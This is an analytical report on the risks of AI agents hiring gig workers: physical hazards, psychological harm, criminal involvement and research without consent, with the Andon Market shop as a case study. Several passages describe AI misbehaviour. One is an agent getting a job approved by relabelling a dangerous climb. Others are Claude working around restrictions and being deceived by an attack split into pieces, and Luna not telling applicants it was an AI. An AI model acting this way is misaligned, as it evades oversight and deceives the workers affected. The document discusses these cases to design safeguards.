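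A hirer has to compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose scaffolding for the Ohio house costs $1,500. It would prevent at most $35 in expected harm, so the formula does not require it. A company that considers only scaffolding might conclude that it may send the worker up with no protection. It will reach the better conclusion, that nobody should climb, only if somebody has thought of the pole. The hirer therefore has to work through the hierarchy of controls before doing the arithmetic.

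The formula also concerns breach, so it matters in court only if the hirer owed the worker a duty, and in California a hirer often does not. Judges normally base damages on things such as lost earnings rather than the official value of a statistical life, so the award for a low-paid worker's death can be small. The official value is better for deciding whether to post a job because it is the same for everyone.

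Another weakness is that the formula weighs the insurer's $10 against the worker's possible death as if the same party bore both, when the insurer saves the money by not buying the pole and the worker risks the fall. Australia's "grossly disproportionate" test partly corrects for this, and would probably require the insurer to buy the $10 pole even if the expected loss were only $9.

### Whether to post, change, refer or refuse

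The AI agent should change a job whenever a safer method costs less than the harm it prevents, and then repeat the check. It can post the job by itself if the job is not on the list of reserved jobs below, no unanswered question could change the decision, and the expected loss is $10 or less.

The $10 threshold comes from the cost of a human review. If an employee who costs the company $60 an hour needs five minutes to read a job, the review costs $5. If the review halves the risk on average, it is worth doing once the expected loss exceeds $10. A builder that does not trust its estimates should choose a lower threshold.

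The threshold has to apply to the total across all workers, so even the bakery listing, at $5 a photographer, would need human review once it went to three people. Otherwise an AI agent could send a mildly dangerous template to hundreds of people without anyone reviewing it first.

A job that fails any of these tests goes to a human, who can call the homeowner or approve a bigger budget. The company should refuse the job if nobody can find out whether a serious hazard exists, if no qualified worker is available, or if the principal will not pay for a safer method. It should not post the job with more warnings instead, because they would not reduce the danger.

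The check should run in separate software that can block the posting, and the agent builder should set the hazard list and the risk figures. Otherwise, an AI agent could get a photograph approved by describing the climb as "outdoor photography" or choosing a smaller multiplier. Anthropic's October report described Claude working around restrictions to finish tasks.

In Ohio, the revised job might read: "Photograph the roof from the ground with the pole camera we supply. Do not use a ladder. The power line is on the north side, so work from the south side only." The AI agent can post this if the homeowner has confirmed where the line runs and the pole cannot reach it. If the pictures are useless, a human should decide whether to send a roofer.

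### Jobs that should always go to a human

Australia's model regulations require a written safety plan, called a safe work method statement, before high-risk construction work begins. High-risk work includes jobs with a risk of falling more than two metres, jobs on or near live electrical installations, and jobs on or beside a road in use. Photographing a finished roof is not normally construction work, but the same dangers can kill the photographer. A hirer should therefore apply the same rule to every job that an AI agent posts, whether or not it is construction work.

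The proposal below adds occupied homes. The figures are for the United States and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026).

| Job | Where the limit should be | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Work at height | Any roof, ladder or unguarded edge, however low | 666 workers died in falls to a lower level |
| Live roads | Standing in the road or stepping into it, including onto a traffic island | Vehicles killed 369 workers on foot, 19 per cent more than in 2023 |
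| Electricity | Touching wiring that may be live, or using a long tool near an overhead line | 130 workers died from exposure to electricity |
| Occupied homes | Going past the front door while someone else may be inside | The AI agent cannot see who or what is in the house |

The rule for heights has no minimum height because low falls kill too. Only about one in nine of the year's fatal falls, slips and trips was from more than 30 feet. Similarly, the rule for roads covers more than road crews because only 61 of the 369 people killed on foot died in road work zones.

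These totals support sending such jobs to a human for approval, but they do not show how dangerous each kind of job is, because they do not count the hours people spent on ladders or beside traffic. The case for including homes is weaker still and rests mainly on workers' accounts. Including homes is also the most expensive part of the proposal, because cleaners, movers and handymen nearly always go inside. Someone who has to approve 300 near-identical cleaning jobs a day will soon stop reading them, so a company could have a person approve a type of job once and look again only when the address or the task is unusual. This would also reduce the cost.

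### How often gig workers get hurt

Apparently nobody has counted injuries among people hired by AI agents. The best evidence on gig workers concerns delivery riders. *A Price Too High* found that more than 21 per cent of 1,650 delivery workers in New York City had been injured or assaulted on the job. In *Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents*, 44.1 per cent of 563 Brazilian workers reported an accident at work within the past year, and about five in six of those accidents happened in traffic.

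Alrashidi, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, combined 23 studies from several countries. They estimated that 25 per cent of food delivery workers had had a road accident and that 43 per cent had lower-back problems. The studies varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to any particular city. The studies also used different questionnaires and covered different periods, most often the previous 12 months.

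These figures don't measure the risk of a single errand. Nearly nine in ten of the workers in the combined studies rode motorcycles, often for eight hours a day. Someone who walks to a bakery to take one photograph is much less exposed to traffic. Surveys can also overstate or understate the risk, because injured riders may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about accidents, and badly injured ones may have quit before the survey.

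Odd jobs are closer to what AI agents post, but the evidence on them is thinner. For *Health and Safety in the Gig Economy*, Kaldahl (2020) interviewed 34 people who worked through Taskrabbit. Many had no safety concerns. Others described lifting furniture alone when the job needed two people, or arriving at a building job where nobody had provided safety equipment. Most did not know who would be responsible if they got hurt. The study cannot give an injury rate, but it shows how ordinary jobs became dangerous, often because the client had left something out of the description.

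### Closing the doors of stopped Waymo cars

Companies already use gig workers to help machines that have stopped in the street. A driverless Waymo taxi cannot drive away if a passenger has left a door open. In February 2026, a driver for the delivery platform DoorDash posted a screenshot of a job offer to close one in Atlanta. The job paid $6.25, plus $5 on completion (Gioino, 2026, *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*).

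Waymo and DoorDash confirmed the story in a joint statement that appears in 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. They said they were running a pilot programme in Atlanta that notifies nearby DoorDash drivers when an open door stops a Waymo car. They did not specify which company pays the drivers (The Washington Times, 2026), and an injured driver would need to know that. The news reports also leave unclear whether a person approves each offer, so this may not be a case of an AI agent hiring anyone, but an AI agent could easily post the same job.

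Waymo had used a similar arrangement in Los Angeles since at least December 2025. Bonos reports in *When robot taxis get stuck, a secret army of humans* that the company summoned towing firms through an app called Honk. Evangelica Cuevas, who owns one of the firms, said she received about $22 to $24 for closing a door. She said she and her workers did not always get the car's exact location and could spend up to an hour looking for it, sometimes on foot. A Waymo spokeswoman replied that the cars have a second source of GPS data, so the company can still track them.

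None of these reports mentions an injury, but the work can be dangerous. A passer-by in Los Angeles told Bonos that he stepped into the street late at night to close a Waymo's door after a driver stuck behind the car started honking. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* points out that a stopped car can hold up traffic. A paid worker may therefore have to approach the car among impatient drivers.

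Under the procedure above, software could post the job without review if the car is beside the kerb with its open door facing the pavement. If the car is in a traffic lane, the job should go to a human, who might send a trained roadside crew with warning lights instead. Waymo should be able to tell from the car's sensors which situation applies, and it could include that in the offer along with the exact location.

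Self-closing doors would eliminate the job. *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) reports that Waymo and DoorDash expected future vehicles to have such doors but gave no date. Bonos wrote that Waymo was testing a van from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr with sliding doors that close automatically. The Ojai, which appears to be the same van, became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026, but not in Atlanta (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Until the older cars are gone, the cheapest precaution is to remind passengers to shut the door, so that nobody has to walk into traffic to do it.

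### How the check can fail

The procedure can miss dangers if it starts from a wrong description of the site. Most of the people Kaldahl interviewed who had been in dangerous situations had either underestimated the job or not learned what it was until they arrived. One woman arrived to clean a home and found a pit bull that tried to bite her. Even a job that the worker understands beforehand can be dangerous. One man hurt his neck moving a massage chair that weighed about 300 pounds on a curving staircase, and the worker helping him fainted.

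An AI agent that reads "move one chair" would approve the job, but it should first ask for the chair's weight, the number of stairs and a photograph. It should treat the client's answers with some caution, because a client who wants a cheap mover has a reason to leave things out. Even accurate answers can be out of date by the time the worker arrives, so the worker also needs a way to change or stop the job after it has started.

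**Time pressure** can make a safe route dangerous. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, a review from August 2026, describes riders who speed or ride against the traffic when roads are congested and the deadline is strict. The review presents deadlines as a plausible but not established cause of injuries. In *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a study of what riders write about their work, many riders say they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time. Riders have an interest in blaming the deadline, but their claim is believable.

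An AI agent should treat a deadline as a hazard and drop it unless the principal has a reason for it. When the deadline matters, the agent can look up the journey time at legal speeds and add a margin for rain or a wrong turn. Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* reports that workers' protests in India led the government to restrict promises of ten-minute delivery.

**Pay can reward risk.** The DoorDash driver in Atlanta would get the last $5 only after closing the door. A driver who found the car in a fast lane and walked away would lose almost half the money. In the Ohio job, if the AI agent rejects blurred pictures and withholds the $25, a worker with a ladder in the van may decide to climb after all. The insurer should pay for the visit even if the pictures are poor, and pay a worker who turns back because the site looks unsafe.

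The agent should also not raise the fee automatically when nobody accepts a job. If six people have turned down a job on a roof at $25, they may have noticed a danger the check missed. Offering $60 does not make the roof safer, and it may persuade the person who most needs the money to take the risk.

The hardest cases involve **workers who cannot afford to refuse**, because the hirer may take their acceptance as a sign that the job is safe. In the New York study, workers who depended entirely on delivery platforms were 61 per cent more likely to have been injured than those with other work. Alrashidi and colleagues include a study of 5,746 Chinese riders, where dependence on the income also predicted injuries, partly because those riders took on more work. Both findings are correlations and may partly reflect the extra time that people who depend on the apps spend on the road. But delivery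 workers in the Gulf told Human Rights Watch that they cycled in extreme heat because they could not afford to turn down orders.

Platforms can add to the pressure by recording refusals. One of Kaldahl's interviewees declined a job she thought was unsafe, and her acceptance rating on Taskrabbit fell. By contrast, turning down the Waymo offer would not have affected the driver's rating, according to *Waymo is giving DoorDash drivers money to help shut the doors*. A principal usually cannot change a platform's rating system, but it can make sure that its own AI agent does not mark down people who refuse a job on safety grounds. It can also make sure that the listing goes to a human after such a refusal, before the agent offers the job to anyone else.

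## Checking a task for psychological harm and legal danger

An AI agent needs a second check for distress, involvement in a crime, and research without consent, because the hazard list covers only physical danger. With that list alone, the agent could pay someone to watch a video of a killing, have a courier unknowingly carry stolen goods, or include a worker in an experiment without their agreement.

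Suppose a company in Manchester runs a video-sharing website, and users have reported 400 videos as too violent. The company's AI agent hires people through a gig platform, at £14 an hour, to watch those videos and decide which to remove.

### When negligence law compensates psychiatric injury

In England, a claimant must have a psychiatric illness that a doctor can diagnose, such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Fear, disgust and a week of bad sleep are not enough, however careless the company was.

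English courts are most willing to allow claims for psychiatric injury when the defendant also put the claimant in physical danger. In *Page v Smith* (1995), a driver was physically unhurt in a collision but said that it had revived his chronic fatigue syndrome. The House of Lords held that the other driver could be liable because some personal injury was foreseeable, even if psychiatric injury was not. If an AI agent sends a worker to demand money from an angry debtor, and the worker develops PTSD after the debtor swings a bottle and misses, this ruling would help the worker's claim.

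People who become ill after seeing someone else get hurt face stricter rules. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991), which followed the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, the House of Lords rejected claims from relatives who had watched it on television. A claimant must have a close tie of love and affection to the victim, have been near the event, and have perceived it directly. Someone who watches a stranger die on a laptop would fail this test. But the test applies to claims against whoever caused the accident, whereas the video reviewer's complaint is that the company gave them harmful work.

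Cases about stress at work are therefore a better guide. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can usually assume an employee can cope with the normal pressures of the job. The High Court of Australia limited that assumption in *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022). Zagi Kozarov, a government solicitor, developed PTSD while working on sexual offence prosecutions, many involving children. The court held that the work was so obviously dangerous to mental health that her employer should have taken precautions from the start.

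A self-employed reviewer would have to persuade a court to impose a similar duty on a hirer. The argument is fairly good, because the company chose the videos and knew why users had reported them, while the worker could not know what a video showed before opening it. Causation may be harder to prove, since someone who reviews videos for five websites may not be able to show which site's videos made them ill.

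American states differ widely on liability for emotional harm. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant can be liable for serious emotional harm if it put the claimant in immediate physical danger, or if the harm arose from an activity or relationship in which carelessness is especially likely to cause such harm. Reviewing violent videos could fit the second description, but a court would have to decide that.

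### What regulators mean by psychosocial hazards

Safety regulators can act before anyone has a diagnosis. They use the term "psychosocial hazard" for anything about the work that can cause psychological harm. Examples include traumatic events, bullying, excessive demands, too little control over the job and poor support, as True (2026) explains in *NSW WHS Laws*. In December 2025, Victoria became the last Australian state to adopt regulations on these hazards. The national model law defines health to include psychological health, so the Sydney printing company's duties to its courier also covered distress.

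Regulators have used these powers. SafeWork NSW ordered the University of Technology Sydney to pause a restructuring because poor consultation had created a "serious and imminent risk of psychological harm", according to True. The regulator's guidance on AI lists three common design faults: tools that bombard workers with automated feedback, systems that leave no room for judgement, and machines that set a relentless pace. An AI agent would have all three if it sent a message after every pause, allowed only two answers, and assigned a new video the moment the last one ended.

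True warns that monitoring someone more closely than necessary puts their health at risk, and that a business can do this by accident when it leaves monitoring to AI. An AI agent that needs proof of a delivery should ask for one photograph at the end instead of tracking the courier's location all afternoon.

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act counts impairment of a person's mental condition as personal injury. The general duty in American federal law covers only death and serious physical harm, so it gives video reviewers little protection even if they are employees.

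The average psychological injury claim in New South Wales cost A$288,542 in 2024–25. At that cost, the expected loss from a job exceeds A$10 if the chance of such an injury is more than about one in 29,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for a particular video or an argument on a doorstep. An agent builder should therefore list the kinds of job that need human review for psychological harm instead of relying on a calculation.

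### Facebook's settlement with its moderators

Large websites have long hired people, usually through other companies, to look at disturbing posts. Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts as a contractor's employee, sued Facebook in California in 2018, saying the work had given her PTSD. Facebook was not her employer, so the case relied partly on the argument that Facebook had retained control of how moderators worked.

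In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 11,250 moderators who had worked for its contractors in four states, or roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive much more. Facebook also agreed to make its contractors provide counselling, and to let moderators mute videos and watch them in black and white.

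Because the case settled, no court decided whether Facebook owed the moderators a duty. The settlement does show that a company can require precautions for people it does not employ. The website in Manchester would find it hard to argue that muting a video is too burdensome.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for a contractor called Sama. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records another allegation, that the job advertisements did not warn applicants what the work involved. After Meta closed the Nairobi operation in 2023, more than 180 other moderators sued over their dismissal.

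Meta argued that it had no base in Kenya and had not employed the moderators. In June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya treated Meta as their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Meta's own software (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). He also called Meta the owner of the digital workplace (NTV Kenya, *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators*). He ordered Facebook to provide medical and psychiatric care. Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the moderators, reported that Facebook and Sama also had to keep paying them until the full hearing.

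These were interim orders. Mediation then failed, and in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and allowed both cases to continue. After 28 months, Motaung had established little more than that a Kenyan court could hear his claim.

The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In late April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, as summarised in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). It is unclear whether this ruling decided the claims or a procedural point, so it is not safe to treat it as a final judgment. Thirty former moderators have also sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings over trauma, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Meta's responsibility was still in dispute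 on 17 November, when Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, described a new call for compensation from The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation.

### Duties that pass through an intermediary

Meta has said it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya court finds Meta can be sued over moderator layoffs*. Such a requirement protects workers only if someone checks that the contractor follows it, and it does not address hazards the client controls, such as the choice of videos and the design of the software.

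Ongaya's reasoning would apply naturally to a principal whose AI agent chooses the videos, sets accuracy targets and measures how fast people work. Such a principal may be closer to the worker than Meta was, with no contractor like Sama in between. But the order was interim and made under Kenyan law, and courts in England or California do not have to follow it.

The moderators' experience is also a poor guide to the risks of short jobs. According to Newsday, they described eight hours a day of horrific material with little counselling. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes some who reported PTSD, depression, insomnia and suicidal thoughts. Someone who watches only ten clips faces a much smaller risk. However, a gig worker has no colleagues to talk to, and may watch ten clips for each of several hirers who don't know about one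 another.

The company in Manchester should use the hierarchy of controls here too. Software can sort the 400 videos first, so people see only the doubtful ones. Reviewers can start with a blurred still image, work for an hour at most, and skip any video without losing pay. The company should also arrange for them to speak to a counsellor. The AI agent must never send out suspected images of child sexual abuse, because possessing or sharing them is a crime. A trained employee should handle any such images under the legal reporting rules.

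### How a worker can be drawn into a crime

A worker can also commit a crime, or help with one, without seeing anything disturbing. Krook asks who would be guilty if an AI agent carried out a crime through the people it hired. His introduction promises three scenarios:

- A user sets a lawful goal, such as making money, and the AI agent pursues it by setting up an illegal pyramid scheme.
- The user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they told the agent to do.
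- A user has a team of AI agents commit a crime, and these recruit more agents and people, who may each know only part of the plan.

His full analysis adds an identifiable user who deliberately plans a crime, and a group of users who give instructions together. In each of the five scenarios, he considers the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear guilt in one and no liability in nine, while the other ten depend on matters such as knowledge or negligence. The nine findings of no liability overstate the problem, because five concern the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute. But the pyramid scheme is a gap, since the user and the developer did not intend it and the workers may not have understood it.

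The worker's guilt depends mainly on what they knew. English law calls someone an innocent agent if another person uses them to commit a crime without their knowledge. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. She did not know about the poison, so only Saunders was guilty of murder.

*Johnson v Youden* (1950) shows what a person must know to be guilty of helping someone commit an offence. A builder sold a house for more than the legal maximum, and three solicitors in one firm acted in the sale. Two were not guilty of helping him because they did not know about the extra payment. The third was guilty because he knew about it, even though he misunderstood the law.

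| What the worker knows | Likely position in England |
|---|---|
| Nothing that points to a crime | Not guilty of an offence that requires knowledge or intent |
| All the important facts, but not that the act is illegal | Usually guilty, because ignorance of the law is rarely a defence |
| Enough to suspect a crime, and deliberately avoids asking | A court may treat the worker as having known |
| The criminal plan, and helps anyway | Guilty, and can receive the same sentence as the main offender |

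Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, someone in England who does an act that could help a crime commits an offence if they believe that the crime will happen and that the act will help, even if the crime never takes place. Krook is therefore too reassuring in suggesting that people who helped would escape liability in that case unless they had encouraged the crime. A worker who realises halfway through a job that it is meant to help a crime should stop.

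A worker who doesn't know that a task is criminal may still spend years in custody. In 2017, two women took part in the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were acting in a prank video. Malaysia charged them with murder, which carried the death penalty, and they spent two years in custody. Prosecutors then dropped the charge against one woman, who went home, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

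Ordinary errands can also be illegal, and a worker can commit some offences without knowing it. In Great Britain, a person who uses their own car for deliveries without insurance for that use commits an offence even if they believed the policy was valid. An AI agent that hires drivers should therefore ask whether their insurance covers paid deliveries.

### Whether workers should be strictly liable

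Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge. Under that rule, courts would convict even a worker who had asked every sensible question. In his section on workers, however, he sets a milder standard that requires them to know the essential facts of the crime. He also predicts that courts may in time expect workers to take reasonable care with AI agents, for example by questioning a large unexplained transfer of money.

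Holding users strictly liable has some appeal, because they choose the AI agent, set its goal and can often read its plan. It would also discourage them from choosing not to know what the agent does. Krook compares users to the keepers of dangerous animals, who are strictly liable under Britain's Animals Act 1971. But that Act makes keepers pay compensation and doesn't make them criminals, so the comparison supports strict civil liability better than strict criminal liability.

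Applying the proposal to workers is hard to defend because it punishes the person who knows least. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), the Privy Council quashed the conviction of a man who had stayed in Singapore in breach of an order that nobody had told him about. It reasoned that strict liability is justified only if the people subject to it can do something to help enforce the law. A worker who photographs a building for a stranger can ask what the picture is for, but cannot check the answer or see the other jobs.

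Strict liability would still be the wrong rule if it applied only to risks that are common knowledge. A duty of reasonable care already covers a worker who ignored a danger that any reasonable person would have recognised. If a reasonable person would not have recognised the danger, it was not common knowledge and the worker should not be guilty. Strict liability would also drive cautious people away from this work and leave the jobs to those who ask fewer questions.

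### Why the check must cover the whole plan

Suppose two AI agents post identical listings for a photograph of an office entrance. One works for an estate agent preparing a brochure, and the other works for someone who means to harm a person inside. A check of the listing alone has to treat both the same way, even if a more capable model runs it, because the difference is in the rest of the plan.

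The same problem arises when one plan contains many jobs. A commentary in JURIST describes workers who each report one ordinary fact. The AI agent then combines these facts into a picture of a private person's life.

The check should start from the principal's original instruction and cover every job the AI agent has completed, posted or planned, on any platform, as well as who will receive the results. It should group the jobs by the person, address or organisation they concern, and identify what someone could do with the combined results that they could not do with just one. If that use could harm a private person who has not agreed to the plan, a human should review the plan before the agent posts anything more. The check must run again whenever the plan changes.

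The agent builder is in the best position to run this check, because a platform sees only the jobs on its own site. The check would also protect honest principals. Someone who asked an AI agent to make money would learn that its plan was a pyramid scheme before it had recruited anybody.

Dishonest principals are harder to stop, since they can lie about their purpose or divide the plan among several AI agents. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* recounts how, in 2025, hackers told Claude that they were testing a client's defences and split their attack into innocent-looking pieces. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The attack used software instead of hired people, but it shows that a check should not rely only on the stated purpose. Someone who runs an AI agent on their own computer can also switch the check off, which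 leaves only the platform's comparisons between jobs and the worker's doubts to catch a harmful task.

### When the worker becomes a research subject

University researchers normally tell people what a study involves, ask for their consent and let them leave at any time. An independent committee reviews the plan beforehand. In the United States, the federal Common Rule requires these protections for much of the research on people that the government funds or carries out. The rule exempts many low-risk surveys, and a committee can sometimes waive the consent requirement.

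The federal Common Rule generally doesn't cover a study that a private company pays for itself. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to test whether emotions spread online. The users had not specifically agreed to take part. The journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern, but noted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Most principals who use an AI agent to study people would also have no obligation to follow it.

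AI agents can already do much of this work. *Virtuous Machines* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that designed psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people and wrote up the results. The studies dealt with subjects such as visual memory, which are unlikely to upset anyone. In the same year the AI Village, a public project in which several AI agents work towards a shared goal, had its agents run an experiment on people. The agents recruited a few dozen participants but left out the experimental condition, so the study could not test anything. An independent reviewer would probably have noticed that the study would waste the participants' time.

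But review does not always protect people. In April 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. In some comments the AI posed as a trauma counsellor or a victim of abuse. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding.

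A paid job makes it harder to notice that research is taking place. Someone who accepts £14 to fill in a form has not consented to an experiment on how people react to insults, and may not feel free to leave if they need the money. An AI agent could also start an experiment that nobody asked for. For example, it might send friendly messages to half the applicants and urgent ones to the rest to find out who will accept less pay.

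A reasonable rule, stricter than the law in most places, is to require informed consent and independent review whenever a study deceives people, may upset them, collects sensitive information or involves anyone who has not accepted the job. Simpler studies, such as an AI agent's comparison of two job titles, would not usually need a committee's review.

### A checklist before posting

The AI agent should treat "don't know" as "yes" until somebody finds out.

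| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Could the worker see violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing material? | Let software do the job, or blur, mute and limit what people see |
| Might someone at the site be angry, frightened or grieving? | Write or telephone instead, or send a trained person |
| Does the AI agent collect more about the worker than it needs as proof? | Ask for one photograph or message at the end |
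| Could the job be illegal for this worker, given the place and their licence and insurance? | Change the job or refuse it |
| Could the results of all the jobs together harm someone? | Have a human review the whole plan |
| Does the plan work only if the worker doesn't know its purpose? | Have a human review it, and normally refuse |
| Is the aim to learn how the worker or anyone else behaves? | Apply the rule on consent and independent review |

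### A visit to a stranger in Leeds

An AI agent drafts this job: "Ring the bell at this address at 6 pm, hand over a bunch of flowers and describe how the person reacts. £20." The listing would be the same for either purpose below.

The principal says that the flowers are a thank-you present for the woman at the address, who once taught them, and that they want to know whether she likes the flowers. This is probably true. But if she is avoiding the principal, the worker's description would confirm where she lives and when she is at home.

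The AI agent should remove the fixed time and the description, because a flower delivery needs neither. It should also ask the woman, through the school, whether she would accept a delivery, and check whether any other job concerns her. If she agrees, it can post the job and ask the worker only to confirm the delivery. If nobody can reach her, or the principal insists on the description, a human should decide and refuse unless the principal can show that she would welcome the visit.

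A company says it wants to study how people respond to unexpected presents, and plans to repeat the visit at 200 addresses. The people who open their doors are research subjects, and none of them has agreed to take part. The worker also faces a greater risk than a reader of the single listing would expect. If one visit in 100 leads to a threat, the chance of at least one threat in 200 visits is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

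The AI agent should not post this job. The company could instead recruit adults who agree to receive an unannounced visit during a given month, and have an independent committee review the plan. The company should pay workers in full even if they leave a doorstep where they feel unsafe. A human should approve the first few visits and read the workers' reports before the AI agent books the rest.

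## Informing the worker, directing the job and stopping it

Once a job has passed these checks and someone has accepted it, the AI agent has to manage the worker. The best-documented example is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and games. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened it in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna a company card and $100,000, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, according to SFist (2026). By August, some reports named a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

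### How Luna hired and supervised staff

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after one call, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that leading with this in a job listing would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants". This is a poor reason for staying silent, because applicants who would turn down a job if they knew an AI agent ran the shop need to know that before they decide. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, includes the silence among the problems the experiment revealed.

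The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. Luna could also watch the shop through security cameras, but it is unclear from the published accounts how much it used them to supervise people. If the aim is only to check attendance, a sign-in at the start of each shift reveals much less about employees than continuous video.

Luna was a lenient boss. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had". Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an AI agent called Mona. According to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, Luna and Mona between them approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law.

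### The dismissal in August

Another employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna's own handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna had lost track of the handbook. It formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna proposed only a warning. A researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week trial as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires, Luna had advised that a human have the conversation.

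LobsterBlog, drawing on a report in TIME, argues that Luna dismissed the worker because the human manager asked a leading question. This is partly right, since Luna moved from a warning to dismissal only after a second prompt, but according to TechFeed that prompt supplied a relevant fact. Andon Labs concedes the main point in a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), saying "we had to remind her to act".

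The case is therefore fairly good evidence that AI managers can fail to act at all, though it is only weak evidence that they are ruthless. Here the inaction meant several extra weeks of work for a late employee, but it would be much worse for a courier who had crashed and stopped replying. Nobody should rely on an AI agent to notice a missed message on its own, and a simple timer outside the model can do this instead.

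### The same decisions with other models

TechFeed reports that Andon Labs replayed both the dismissal and Luna's choice of a replacement with seven AI models, three times each.

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the late employee | Four of the seven models recommended it all three times; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
| Dismiss the late employee, with the older GPT-4o added later | Recommended in 20 per cent of runs |
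| Hire the replacement | Recommended in all 21 runs |
| Hire the replacement, after a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | 18 of 21 runs called for a reference check first |
| Hire the replacement, after a paid trial shift but no reply from any referee | 17 of 21 runs still recommended hiring |

Andon Labs concluded that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. Three runs per model are too few to establish much. A model that recommends dismissal only 37 per cent of the time would still recommend it in all three runs about one time in 20. People also wrote the question for the replays in advance, so the results do not show whether any model would have raised the problem unprompted.

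The hiring results matter more for safety. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the candidate had missed the first interview. Luna and most of the models kept recommending the candidate until Andon Labs required at least one reference, which nobody could obtain. An AI agent that hires someone for roof work needs the same kind of fixed requirement, because it may stop being cautious once a candidate has done one good shift.

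All of this evidence concerns one shop and one dismissal, and it comes from a company that benefits from the publicity. The employees work indoors, know that researchers are watching and can talk to people at Andon Labs. Their experience is weak evidence about strangers whom an AI agent hires for ten minutes beside a road, and it is no evidence of how often such workers get hurt.

### Why employing the staff settles who owes the duty

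Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Andon Labs is also the principal, the agent builder and the tenant of the building. Under California law, it owes its employees a safe workplace and workers' compensation, so if a shelf falls on one of them, nobody has to decide whether software can hire people or who owns an account. Andon Labs is also responsible for an unlawful rota, even if Luna wrote it.

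On an anonymous marketplace, no company has agreed to be the employer. A court may eventually rule that one is, but until then the worker has no guaranteed pay or known insurance, and may not know whom to name in a claim. Andon Labs settled who owed the duty by signing employment contracts, which an AI agent's good behaviour cannot replace.

A principal who needs someone for weeks, or for dangerous work, can get much of the same clarity by hiring through a staffing agency. The agency employs the worker and arranges the insurance, although the principal usually keeps some safety duties. An agency would be excessive for a single photograph of a bakery, but the principal should at least tell the worker who is responsible.

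### What to tell the worker before they accept

A short notice can cover six points. No country appears to require all six for every gig job, but a careful hirer can include them at almost no cost.

| The worker should know | In the bakery job |
|---|---|
| That an AI agent is hiring | "An AI agent posted this job and will answer your messages" |
| Who is legally responsible | The directory company's registered name and address |
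| The purpose | To check whether the bakery still operates there |
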